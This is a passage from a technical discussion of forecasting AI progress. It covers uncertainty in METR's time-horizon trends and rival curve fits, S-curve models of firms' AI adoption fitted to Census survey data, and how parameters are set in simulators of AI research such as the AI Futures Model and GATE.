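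Published intervals for AI trends leave out most of this uncertainty. METR's interval for the doubling time comes from resampling tasks and attempts, and Malo and colleagues' comes from resampling AI models. Neither includes shocks that accumulate after the last measurement. METR's regression treats a model's distance from the line as temporary, so a model far above the line affects the prediction for the next one only by slightly tilting the fit. A random walk instead predicts the next model from where the last one ended up. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk predicted costs more accurately on average than a regression did, especially over short periods.

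### Four shapes that fit the same record

All of this takes it for granted that the trend is a straight line on a log scale. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested that assumption by refitting METR's task results with other shapes. The analysis used an item response model, a method from educational testing. The chance that an AI model succeeds at a task has the same form as the ECI formula, with single tasks in place of whole benchmarks:

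p = σ(d(A − B))

A is the AI model's ability, B is the task's difficulty, and d is the slope, called the task's discrimination. Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, plus a random term for each task, because some one-hour tasks are much harder for AI than others. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Ability follows a curve over time, plus a random term for each AI model. Moss fitted everything at once, so the trend's uncertainty includes the uncertainty about tasks.

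Four curves for ability fitted the 1.1 data, which ran to December 2025, about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. A linear curve for ability means exponential growth in the horizon. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon were very different:

| Curve for ability | Parameters | Reaches one month (95% interval) | Reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
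|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The table appears to use a calendar month of about 720 hours, whereas METR counts a month as 167 working hours. The linear fit has a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), so it would pass 167 hours about nine months before the date shown. The table's dates are therefore not directly comparable with METR's forecast of a one-month horizon.

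Curves that fit the past about equally well can still give forecasts this far apart. Suppose that growth accelerates steadily over a three-year record, from 2.25 doublings a year to 3.75. The best straight line through that curve is never more than 0.38 of a doubling away from it, a factor of 1.3, which is well within the error of a single horizon estimate. If the acceleration continues, the line falls short by 1.4 doublings one year after the record ends and by 2.9 doublings after two years. The gap grows roughly with the square of the distance from the middle of the record.

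Moss also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, as a runaway process would. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, so a singularity date estimated by fitting such a curve to these data mostly reflects the prior assumption.

The data do rule out some growth curves. The power-law curve can bend either way, and its posterior gave no support to growth slower than exponential. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbolic curve. METR also rejects a logistic curve for the horizon because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it does not show that no ceiling exists.

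The choice of shape therefore depends largely on the prior, which has to be justified by arguments from outside the record. Growth could accelerate if AI speeds up AI research, which some simulators model explicitly, or it could slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the 1.1 results, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A forecaster who gives the linear and quadratic curves equal weight gets an average date of about April 2031 for the 125-year horizon. The data barely change those weights, because both curves fit about equally well.

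The model treats human task times as exact, so Moss's intervals are also too narrow, as Moss acknowledges. AI coding assistants chose the priors, and Moss did not test how sensitive the results were to them. This is a serious gap because the forecast depends so heavily on the priors.

### Replies to the reanalysis

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the alternative curves would probably fit the earlier models badly. He guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. His objection was sensible, since curvature is easier to detect in a longer record.

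Moss then refitted all the curves to the combined data from both suites. Their scores moved closer together, to within about three points. Adding the older models revealed a kink in the trend shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and no single smooth curve fit it well. Moss concluded that the 1.1 data alone were probably better for forecasting. Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer records reduce errors applies when the same process continues throughout. If the process changed in 2024, the older points mostly reflect a process that has ended.

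Moss had wanted to fit two straight lines joined at a break, but the fits took too long. A data science student in the thread later did so and estimated that the break fell in early 2024, with the slope rising from 0.41 to 3.14. When the student weighted the broken line and a single line by how well they predicted, the broken line got 64% of the weight, but the student called this a lean and said the two fitted almost equally well. The newer data also offers little evidence for the slope before the break. METR's January comparison includes only two models from 2023, both versions of GPT-4, with horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes.

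A break also makes extrapolation harder to justify. The broken line fits the past a little better and gives a faster forecast, but extrapolating it requires assuming that the growth rate changed once and will not change again.

In the longest exchange, which was about 80% horizons, Moss distinguished two meanings of "80% success". The typical horizon is the length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task. The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For example, suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, but half the tasks of that length are easier, with 97% success, and half are harder, with 35%. Its average success rate is 66%.

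Moss claimed that METR reports something like the typical horizon and so overstates the marginal horizon roughly tenfold. Kwa answered that METR fits its logistic curve to all attempts at all tasks of each length, including the hard ones, so its figure is closer to the marginal horizon. For the latest model in the comparison, he put METR's figure at 42 minutes, between Moss's typical horizon of around 110 minutes and marginal horizon of about 5 minutes. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figure was the typical horizon but did not accept that it was the marginal horizon.

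Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and also calculated marginal horizons. His 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, whereas Moss's were a tenth of METR's. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose length is only a researcher's estimate. Moss included these tasks when measuring how much difficulty varies, so errors in the estimates looked like real variation between tasks. Barry's explanation is plausible, since a wider spread directly lowers the marginal horizon, but nobody in the thread tested it by rerunning Moss's model without those tasks. METR (2026) has described its 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought", and gives this as one reason it has not yet replaced its two-parameter curve with one that can fit high and low success rates separately.

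The dispute affects estimates of what current systems can do reliably more than it affects long-range dates. In Moss's linear fit, switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the predicted date of an 80% horizon of 125 years by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034. In the quadratic fit, the delay is 10 months. Switching from the quadratic to the linear fit changes the date by about three years or more under either definition.

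### Data that could separate the shapes

Forecasters need precise horizon estimates from a year or more after the fitted data ends to distinguish a linear curve from an accelerating one. In the earlier calculation, the two curves differed by 1.4 doublings after one year, while METR's intervals for its strongest models extend one to two doublings on either side. One new model would therefore not be enough to distinguish the curves, but several might be if they did not share most of their error.

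*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the related complaint that METR's chart shows a trend over several years but not over shorter periods. Its example is that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet was obviously better. Requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether two models differ, because part of the error cancels when both attempt the same tasks. But detecting a change in the growth rate requires comparing at least three points in time, and errors that vary with task length cancel less completely.

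Those errors can even create an apparent change in growth. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's horizons for 26 AI models, replacing METR's straight line between human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. The new curve predicted held-out results better, and it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability can raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain. A forecaster who measured progress in true human time could therefore see a burst of growth that came from the tasks rather than from faster gains in ability.

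METR's published horizons seem to have escaped most of this problem, partly by luck. After rescaling, they match Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability with an R² of 0.996, so METR's line is close to a trend in ability. But no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between time and difficulty should stay straight beyond that. Predicting the date of a 125-year horizon therefore requires assuming both that the trend in ability continues and that this relationship stays straight far beyond the longest task.

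The 1.1 suite can no longer provide the necessary data. METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report. Malo and colleagues note that the series ends with models released in April 2026 and that METR no longer actively updates it. They left the highest estimate, 17.4 hours, out of their fit because METR considers the suite reliable only up to 16 hours. Their doubling time of 129 days is almost the same as METR's January figure, so it gives no sign of acceleration, but the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate one.

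METR's new suite is the first source of usable measurements beyond 16 hours. The rise from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to the working week reported in the press, about 40 hours, took roughly a year. That is 2.9 doublings, or one every 4.1 months, which is well within the range of Moss's linear fit. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly below that range. Neither figure is enough to choose between the four curves, because the new suite contains different tasks, and the previous change of suite alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A fair test would refit the curves to models that have attempted both sets of tasks, including enough older models to put the two suites on one scale. No such refit has appeared so far.

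## Fitting adoption curves before growth levels off

Unlike a capability trend, which has no obvious upper limit, adoption can't exceed 100% of firms. Forecasters therefore usually fit adoption with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Forecasts several years ahead depend heavily on that ceiling, but AI adoption is still rising, and data that stop before the curve flattens contain little information about how high the ceiling is.

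### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The logistic curve from the first section solves a simple equation for adoption A, in which K is again the ceiling and r the growth rate:

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K)

When few firms have adopted, the bracketed term is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. As adoption approaches K, the term shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop.

The other standard choice is the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of new products. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the model and its many extensions. If F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, the model is:

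dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F), with A = mF

The ceiling m is the number or share that will ever adopt. The innovation parameter p is the rate at which people adopt without any influence from earlier adopters, and the imitation parameter q sets how much each rise in adoption speeds up the rest. Starting from zero adopters, the solution is:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

New adoptions peak at time log(q/p)/(p + q), which is nine years when p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 a year. With these values, about 1% of the eventual adopters join in the first year. Once half have joined, the remaining ones adopt at a rate of 21% a year.

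If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve with r = q and K = m. The two models are often hard to tell apart in practice. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted both to home solar installations, estimated a p consistent with zero, and found that they described the growth equally well.

### Two ceilings, one record

Dividing the logistic equation by adoption, A, gives the relative growth rate, r(1 − A/K). This rate falls linearly as adoption rises and reaches zero at the ceiling, K. Estimating K therefore requires measuring how quickly the rate is falling, which is difficult when it has barely begun to fall.

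The main US record comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks. For a simple example, assume that 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, which is close to the actual results. Logistic curves with ceilings of 30% and 90% can both pass exactly through these two points:

| Ceiling K | Growth rate r | July 2028 | July 2031 |
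|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.91 a year | 28% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.39 a year | 37% | 62% |

These curves are an illustration, not a forecast. Between the two points, they never differ by more than about 0.2 of a percentage point. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that each survey received about 20,000 responses in late 2025, which implies a sampling error of about 0.3 points if the responses were a simple random sample. One more survey between the two dates would not have been enough to choose between the ceilings.

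More data have since come out. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the survey, lists 24 national values under the same question, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The curves in the table predict 23.0% and 23.3% for October, so both were too low. Least-squares fits to all 24 values give:

| Ceiling K | Typical miss (root mean square) | July 2028 | July 2031 |
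|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.59 points | 29% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.45 points | 43% | 73% |
| None (exponential growth) | 0.43 points | 50% | Over 100% |

The longer record counts against a 30% ceiling, because growth sped up when that curve should have been slowing down. It hardly distinguishes a 90% ceiling from no ceiling. The curve with no ceiling has the smallest error, but it puts more than 100% of firms using AI from spring 2030. The only definite upper limit is therefore the logical one of 100%, which doesn't come from the data. None of the three curves rises fast enough at the end to match the October value.

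Differences between firms provide some indirect evidence about the ceiling. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 50–60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance were already using AI around the end of 2025, so a ceiling of 30% is not a general limit of the technology. But according to Allen, 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, so a ceiling on the share of firms using AI depends mostly on very small businesses, which may have less use for it.

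The ceiling also depends on what counts as adoption. Allen compares the Census figure of 18% at the end of 2025 with figures from two other surveys, in which 41% of workers used generative AI at work and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026. A forecaster can't take the ceiling from one of these measures and use it to forecast another.

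### How the estimates drift

Marketing researchers have known for decades that early estimates of the ceiling are unreliable. Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, noted that the estimated ceiling is often close to the last observed number of adopters. They fitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations and tracked how the estimates changed as they added later observations. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling m rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%.

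Under this average pattern, a forecaster who estimated a ceiling of 30% when 20% of firms had adopted would raise the estimate to 31.5% once adoption reached 22%, and raise it again after that. Each time, the forecaster would predict that growth was about to level off.

A wrong model could cause such drift, for example if the population of possible adopters was growing. To test this, Van Den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from the Bass model itself, and the estimates still drifted by about the same amounts. They attribute the drift to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data contain too little information for the number of parameters, so quite different combinations of m, p and q produce nearly the same curve. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, the record was shorter or adoption was further from its ceiling. Under conditions typical of marketing, least squares could underestimate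 m and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. In six innovations, adding free parameters to the model made the drift worse.

Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that estimates can also drift the other way as data accumulate. They used a more general model in which people differ in their readiness to adopt, so adoption times can be more skewed than the Bass model allows. If the true distribution is skewed further to the left, the estimates of the ceiling and p rise while the estimate of q falls. The reverse happens if it is skewed further to the right, with a longer tail of late adopters. Both patterns appeared in simulated data and in twelve real records.

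The right correction to an early estimate of the ceiling depends on the skew of the whole curve, and much of the evidence about the skew arrives only after the peak. Raising every early estimate by 20% is therefore not a reliable fix. The general model doesn't remove this difficulty. On real data, its forecasts were more accurate than the Bass model's one step ahead, but their accuracy fell faster at two and three steps.

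Two studies of home solar power show how large forecast errors can be and how hard an estimated ceiling can be to interpret. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model fitted to early data missed later quarterly adoption by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of households' decisions. The study attributes the Bass model's failure to fitting it before the data had formed an S-curve. The other solar study estimated a ceiling of 118,600 installations, only 6% above the last count of 112,086. Either the market was nearly full or the estimate was following the last observation, and the model could fit the data closely in both cases.

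### When the survey question changes

Earlier Census data would help pin down the growth rate, but until 16 November 2025 the Bureau asked only whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". From 17 November it asked about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing or accounting. Allen's figures imply that about 9.6% of firms said yes in September 2025, compared with 17.3% in the first survey with the new wording. If a single curve were fitted to both, the change of question would look like two months of very rapid growth.

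A fit can include an offset for the old wording. Leaving out the model discrepancy, the observation equation becomes:

logit z = logit η(t, θ) − cD + ε, where logit x = log(x / (1 − x))

D is 1 for answers to the old question and 0 for answers to the new one. The forecaster estimates the offset c together with the parameters of the curve. The logit scale keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. If adoption kept growing at its usual pace through the two-month gap, c is about 0.6, which means the new wording multiplied the odds of a yes by about 1.8.

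A constant offset looks reasonable for the national figures, because on the logit scale adoption grew by 0.56 in the last year of the old series and at a rate of 0.50 a year in the new one. A constant offset works less well across industries. Allen reports that the jump between the two series was 10.6 points in professional services and 7.5 points in manufacturing, where adoption started much lower. On the logit scale, these jumps are offsets of about 0.5 and 1.0, so a model of separate industries needs an offset for each one.

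With the offset c as a free parameter, the old values still show how fast adoption was growing, but they no longer help to fix its level. If the Bureau had put both questions to comparable firms in the same weeks, the difference would have measured c directly. Because the two series don't overlap, the estimate of c depends on an assumption about growth during the gap.

The old series also shows why it is risky to infer a ceiling from the last few points. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) recalls a chart from September 2025 that appeared to show AI use declining among large firms. Under the new wording, use by firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. Levels before and after the wording change are not comparable, but the later rise was measured entirely under the new wording.

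A second break followed on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" to comply with an executive order. The share of firms saying yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the change. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. A careful fit would give the new wording its own offset, but the first two surveys that used it, at 24.2% and 25.0%, are too few to estimate that offset well.

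### Diffusion models fitted to AI

Few researchers have fitted these models to AI adoption. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) identifies only a few quantitative studies, including one of AI patents and one of more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) used 18 months of data on a document-analysis tool that a large company gave to 1,200 employees. The logistic and Bass curves fit weekly use with errors of 1.76 and 1.84 on the study's scale, and their residuals were strongly correlated from one observation to the next. A model with two components had an error of only 0.41. Weekly use fell and then recovered during the period, which the logistic and Bass curves cannot reproduce because they only rise. The company had also changed the tool twice, from a chat window to a built-in feature and then to an automated agent. The comparison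 measures how well the models fit past data from one company, so it is weak evidence of how well they forecast.

The trough points to a mismatch that also affects the Census data. The Bass model counts first adoptions, whereas the survey measures use in the last two weeks, and firms can stop using AI. Langrené and colleagues describe an extension that subtracts a term μA for users who give up. If p is negligible and q is larger than μ, adoption then levels off at m(1 − μ/q) instead of m. With q = 0.4 and μ = 0.1, it levels off at three-quarters of the possible adopters. A survey of current use could eventually measure that plateau, but it could not determine m and μ separately.

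Other work uses logistic curves for AI without estimating most of their parameters from adoption data. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) give the San Francisco Bay Area a ceiling of 92% and a growth rate of 0.85 a year, and New York a ceiling of 78% and a rate of 0.48. They base the ceilings on the share of occupations that they think AI agents could handle in each region. They take the lower bound for the growth rate, 0.25, from McKinsey's figures on company adoption, and the upper bound, about 2.1, from a Gartner projection for business software. The upper bound is more than eight times the lower, so choosing a rate between them is largely a matter of judgement.

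### Borrowing from earlier technologies

The main remedy for a short adoption record is to add information from technologies whose adoption has already leveled off. The simplest version, which marketers call guessing by analogy, copies the Bass model's parameters p and q from a similar product and takes the third parameter, the ceiling, from market research. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) took all three parameters from other sources because there were too few data points to estimate them. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its AI adoption timeline on how comparable technologies spread in the past.

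A hierarchical model does this more systematically. It assumes that each technology j has its own parameters θⱼ, drawn from a common distribution:

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, T)

Here μ is the typical set of parameters (no longer the drop-out rate), and T describes how much technologies differ. The completed curves provide estimates of both. The resulting distribution is the prior for the new technology, and its influence shrinks as data on that technology accumulate. If earlier technologies differed widely, T is large and their curves only weakly constrain the new one. Langrené and colleagues cite work on environmentally friendly technologies in which Bayesian methods gave accurate estimates from scarce early data.

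They also cite a study in which a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly recombines its best guesses, outperformed Bayesian methods on data from before the sales peak. A better search can help when least squares gets stuck on a poor solution, but it cannot supply information missing from the data. When many ceilings fit almost equally well, the best-fitting one may still be far from the true one.

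Even a prior on the growth rate alone can affect the ceiling, because the data tie the two together. If g is the current relative growth rate, rearranging the logistic equation gives:

K = A / (1 − g/r)

In the two-point example, adoption averaged about 20% and grew by about 30% a year. A growth rate r of 0.4 then implies a ceiling of about 80%, r = 0.5 implies 50%, and r = 0.9 implies 30%. The choice of analogy can therefore determine the long-range forecast.

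AI may spread faster than earlier technologies because firms can often start using it through computers and internet connections they already have, whereas electricity required new wiring and machinery. *Toward a new AI winter?* cites a study of one American university in which AI adoption outpaced classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. If a forecaster takes r = 0.4 from earlier technologies and multiplies it by that factor, keeping current growth unchanged, the implied ceiling falls from about 80% to about 30%. Assuming faster spread lowers the long-range forecast because the same observed growth then implies that adoption is already nearing its ceiling. One university is weak evidence for such an adjustment, but the example shows that correcting only the speed of an analogy can produce a worse forecast than using the analogy uncorrected.

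AI products also improve as they spread, which may raise the ceiling. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single logistic curve has a "low ceiling bias" for this reason and replaces it with three overlapping curves, one for each wave of AI capability. The argument is plausible, and a ceiling estimated from chatbots may well be too low for agents. But three logistic curves have nine parameters, too many to estimate from data that cannot determine even one ceiling, so the heights and dates of the later waves have to come from judgement.

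The choice of earlier technologies can also bias the forecast. Products that never caught on rarely leave a complete S-curve, so forecasts based on completed curves tend to overstate how far a new technology will spread. A forecaster can reduce this bias by including failures and checking how much the result changes when each technology is left out in turn.

Firms' plans are another source of information, but only for the near future. TechInformed reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' expected AI use with their actual use six months later. Firms were too optimistic in late 2023, but at the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were. Six months is too short to show where growth will stop. Firms' reasons for not using AI are more useful for that, and the Census Bureau asks about them in its latest AI supplement (*Large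 Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Firms that have no use for AI lower the level at which adoption will stop, while those waiting for a cheaper or more reliable product may still adopt it later.

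## Simulators of AI research with judged parameters

Extrapolating a curve fitted to dates means assuming that whatever drove growth in the past will keep driving it at the same pace. AI progress could instead slow down if companies run short of chips, electricity, money or researchers, or speed up if AI takes over more of the work of AI research. A structural simulator can represent these changes, unlike a trend line, because it has a separate term for each cause. This is the best argument for building one even if many of its parameters are guesses. Leaving a cause out is also a guess, namely that its effect will be zero or that something else will cancel it.

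Most simulators of AI research use an equation from growth economics known as the Jones model:

dS/dt = R S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, the effective compute that algorithms get from each unit of physical compute. R is research input, which combines human work, AI work and the compute spent on experiments. β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If R grows at a constant rate g, S eventually grows at the rate g/β. Halving the growth rate of research input therefore eventually halves the rate of software progress, in addition to the direct loss from slower growth in compute.

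Automation has the opposite effect. Tom Davidson estimated its size with the Full Takeoff Model, described in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The model estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. With Davidson's best-guess parameters, this takes about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and about five if AI also contributes to research and to the economy that funds it. Both figures are only as reliable as the guessed parameters, but a trend fitted to years with almost no automation contains no information about the difference between them.

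### Fitting the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's simulator has 33 parameters. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the current version, divides the future into three stages but uses the same equations for all of them. In the first, AI takes over coding until an "automated coder" could replace the entire coding staff of an AI company. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers.

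One of the developers explained the fit in the discussion below the post. It has four steps:

1. The developers run the simulator without any AI automation. This gives an effective compute for every past date, so METR's record of horizon against release date becomes a record of horizon against effective compute.
2. They extend that trend to the horizon they think an automated coder would need, and read off the effective compute required.
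3. They fit an automation schedule, an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It has to reach 100% at the level found in step 2, and it has to match their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.
4. They run the simulator forward with automation switched on, many times, drawing the parameters at random from distributions that they have mostly judged.

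The first step treats past progress as the work of people alone. If AI was already speeding up research in the fitted years, effective compute grew faster than in this run, and each doubling of the horizon required more of it. The error should be small for the early years and larger for recent ones.

In the forward runs, automation adds to coding labour through this formula:

L = (∫ Gᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

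Gᵢ is the combined human and AI labour on task i, and ρ sets how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At the default of −2, it hardly does. Suppose AI does half of all coding tasks almost instantly and the human coders move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. Coding labour then rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8. The simulator takes roughly the square root of this, 1.7, because many coders working in parallel get in each other's way. It then combines the result with the computing power available for experiments, which the extra coding does not increase. Automating half the coding therefore speeds up research by much less than a factor of two.

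This gain raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, which automates more tasks. The strength of this loop depends on ρ, on the penalty for parallel work and on the returns to experiments, and forecasters have very little data on any of them.

### What the data constrain

| Quantity in the AI Futures Model | Basis for its value | How far data constrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Present time horizon and doubling time | METR's measurements at 80% success | Fairly well |
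| Recent growth of software efficiency | Estimates of algorithmic progress | Weakly |
| Present speed-up of coding | Reports from AI company staff and a few experiments | Weakly |
| Speed at which AI's research taste improves | How fast AI passed through the human range on other measures | Indirectly |
| Change in difficulty from one horizon doubling to the next | Mostly judgement | Hardly |
| Horizon that an automated coder needs | Judgement | Not at all |
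| Speed of research with unlimited coding labour | Judgement, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201 | Not at all |
| Future growth of compute and staff | Projections | Not yet |

Even AI's current speed-up of coding is uncertain. The December post cites an Anthropic survey in which researchers claimed productivity gains of more than 100%, but also a METR study that found people overestimate how much AI helps them.

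The two judged horizon parameters matter most for the date of the automated coder. One is the horizon it would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, asks whether a month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years, and the discussion also considers values of three and 125 years. The other is how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon gets. Call this factor d, and suppose the next doubling takes c powers of ten of effective compute. If each later doubling takes d times as much as the one before, then n doublings take:

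c(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d), or cn if d = 1

If d is below one, growth is superexponential. The sum then never exceeds c/(1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. The developers favour such a curve because they expect AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, and an exponential trend would never reach an infinite horizon.

The following table shows how the two parameters interact. It assumes, for illustration, a present 80% horizon of one hour and c = 1/3, and gives the further effective compute needed in powers of ten:

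| Effective compute per doubling | One-month horizon | Three-year horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% each time (d = 0.9) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Stays the same (d = 1) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Rises by 5% each time (d = 1.05) | 2.9 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

Whether an automated coder needs a horizon of three years or 125 years hardly matters if d is 0.9, but if d is 1.05, the longer horizon takes almost four more powers of ten. A forecaster who tests one parameter at a time, with d held at 0.9, would wrongly conclude that the required horizon is unimportant.

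The published sensitivity results show the same dependence. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note on a rival model, Thomas Kwa reports that changing d alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing superexponential growth with a plain exponential delays it by five years, to 2034. Also using the doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 brings the date back to 2030. Straight and accelerating curves fit the time horizon record about equally well, so the record cannot be used to choose between them.

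Very different changes to the parameters can also give almost the same forecast, because the horizon parameters affect it only through the effective compute that an automated coder requires. When the developer who explained the fit raised d to 0.99, the automated coder arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. When the developer instead kept d fixed and lengthened the present doubling time to 9.5 months, the dates were December 2039 and February 2044. METR's record can still distinguish the two cases, since it is strong evidence against a doubling time of 9.5 months but almost no evidence for or against a d of 0.99.

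The effective compute required for an automated coder also affects the automation schedule's near-term predictions, because it sets where the schedule reaches 100%. According to Kwa, the schedule levels off at 105% by default so that it can pass through 100%. Suppose AI can do 30% of coding tasks now. If an automated coder needs 2.8 more powers of ten of effective compute, the schedule gives about 65% after the next tenfold increase. If it needs 6.0 more, the schedule gives about 46%. Researchers could therefore test a guess about this requirement within a year or two by repeatedly measuring how much AI speeds up coding, provided that the schedule is in fact S-shaped.

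The length of the later stages depends on different parameters. In summarizing the sensitivity analysis, Kwa singles out the rate at which research taste improves with effective compute. The developers based this rate on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures, which assumes that research taste will improve in a similar way. They also asked 12 people how research taste varies among human researchers, and warn readers to take the answers "with a huge grain of salt".

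### Two simulators anchored to the brain

The Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE start from an estimate of the effective compute needed to train AGI, rather than from time horizons. AGI here means AI that could perform essentially all cognitive tasks (in GATE, all tasks in the economy). The estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which compared the training of an AI system with the computation done by a human brain over a lifetime or by evolution. The Full Takeoff Model's median is about 10^36 operations with the algorithms of the early 2020s. GATE uses 10^36.5, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41.

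Davidson's other main parameter is the gap in effective compute between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. His best guess is four powers of ten, and he considers one to eight plausible. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, hardware efficiency and spending, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Davidson first estimated by hand that the effective compute of the largest training run would grow by about 0.7 powers of ten a year, and by 0.4 once the run could no longer take a rising share of the world's AI chips. At the average of 0.5, crossing the gap takes eight years. The full simulator replaces this constant with growth that depends on investment and automation. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it uses separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research, and the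 output of each period determines the capital, compute and automation available in the next.

GATE instead defines the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run so far and the requirement for AGI. The default of 0.55 implies a gap of about six powers of ten, two more than Davidson's best guess. Epoch AI says it has "only weak evidence" for this parameter. It took the central value from studies suggesting that AI might be able to automate a substantial share of work after another decade of growth in compute.

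GATE also includes saving, investment and the cost of expanding chip production quickly, none of which the AI Futures Model represents in detail. Economists have measured some of these quantities, such as the depreciation of capital, for decades. Others have much thinner support. For hardware, GATE gives the growth rate of efficiency H as:

growth rate = θ I^λ H^(−φ)

I is annual spending on hardware research. Epoch AI chooses θ so that the formula reproduces the current growth rate. With growth of 27.5% a year, spending of $100 billion, an H of 10^18 operations per year per dollar, λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.077, θ is 0.192.

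This guarantees a match with the present for any choice of λ and φ, so the match is no evidence that those values are right. The values affect the results only when spending and efficiency change. With λ = 0.14, doubling the spending raises the growth rate by 10%. With λ = 1, the top of Epoch AI's range, it doubles the growth rate. The default of 0.14 comes from a study of the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data on how research labour affects software. The study found a value of 0.4, which Epoch AI multiplied by 0.35 to convert labour into money and then used for both software and hardware.

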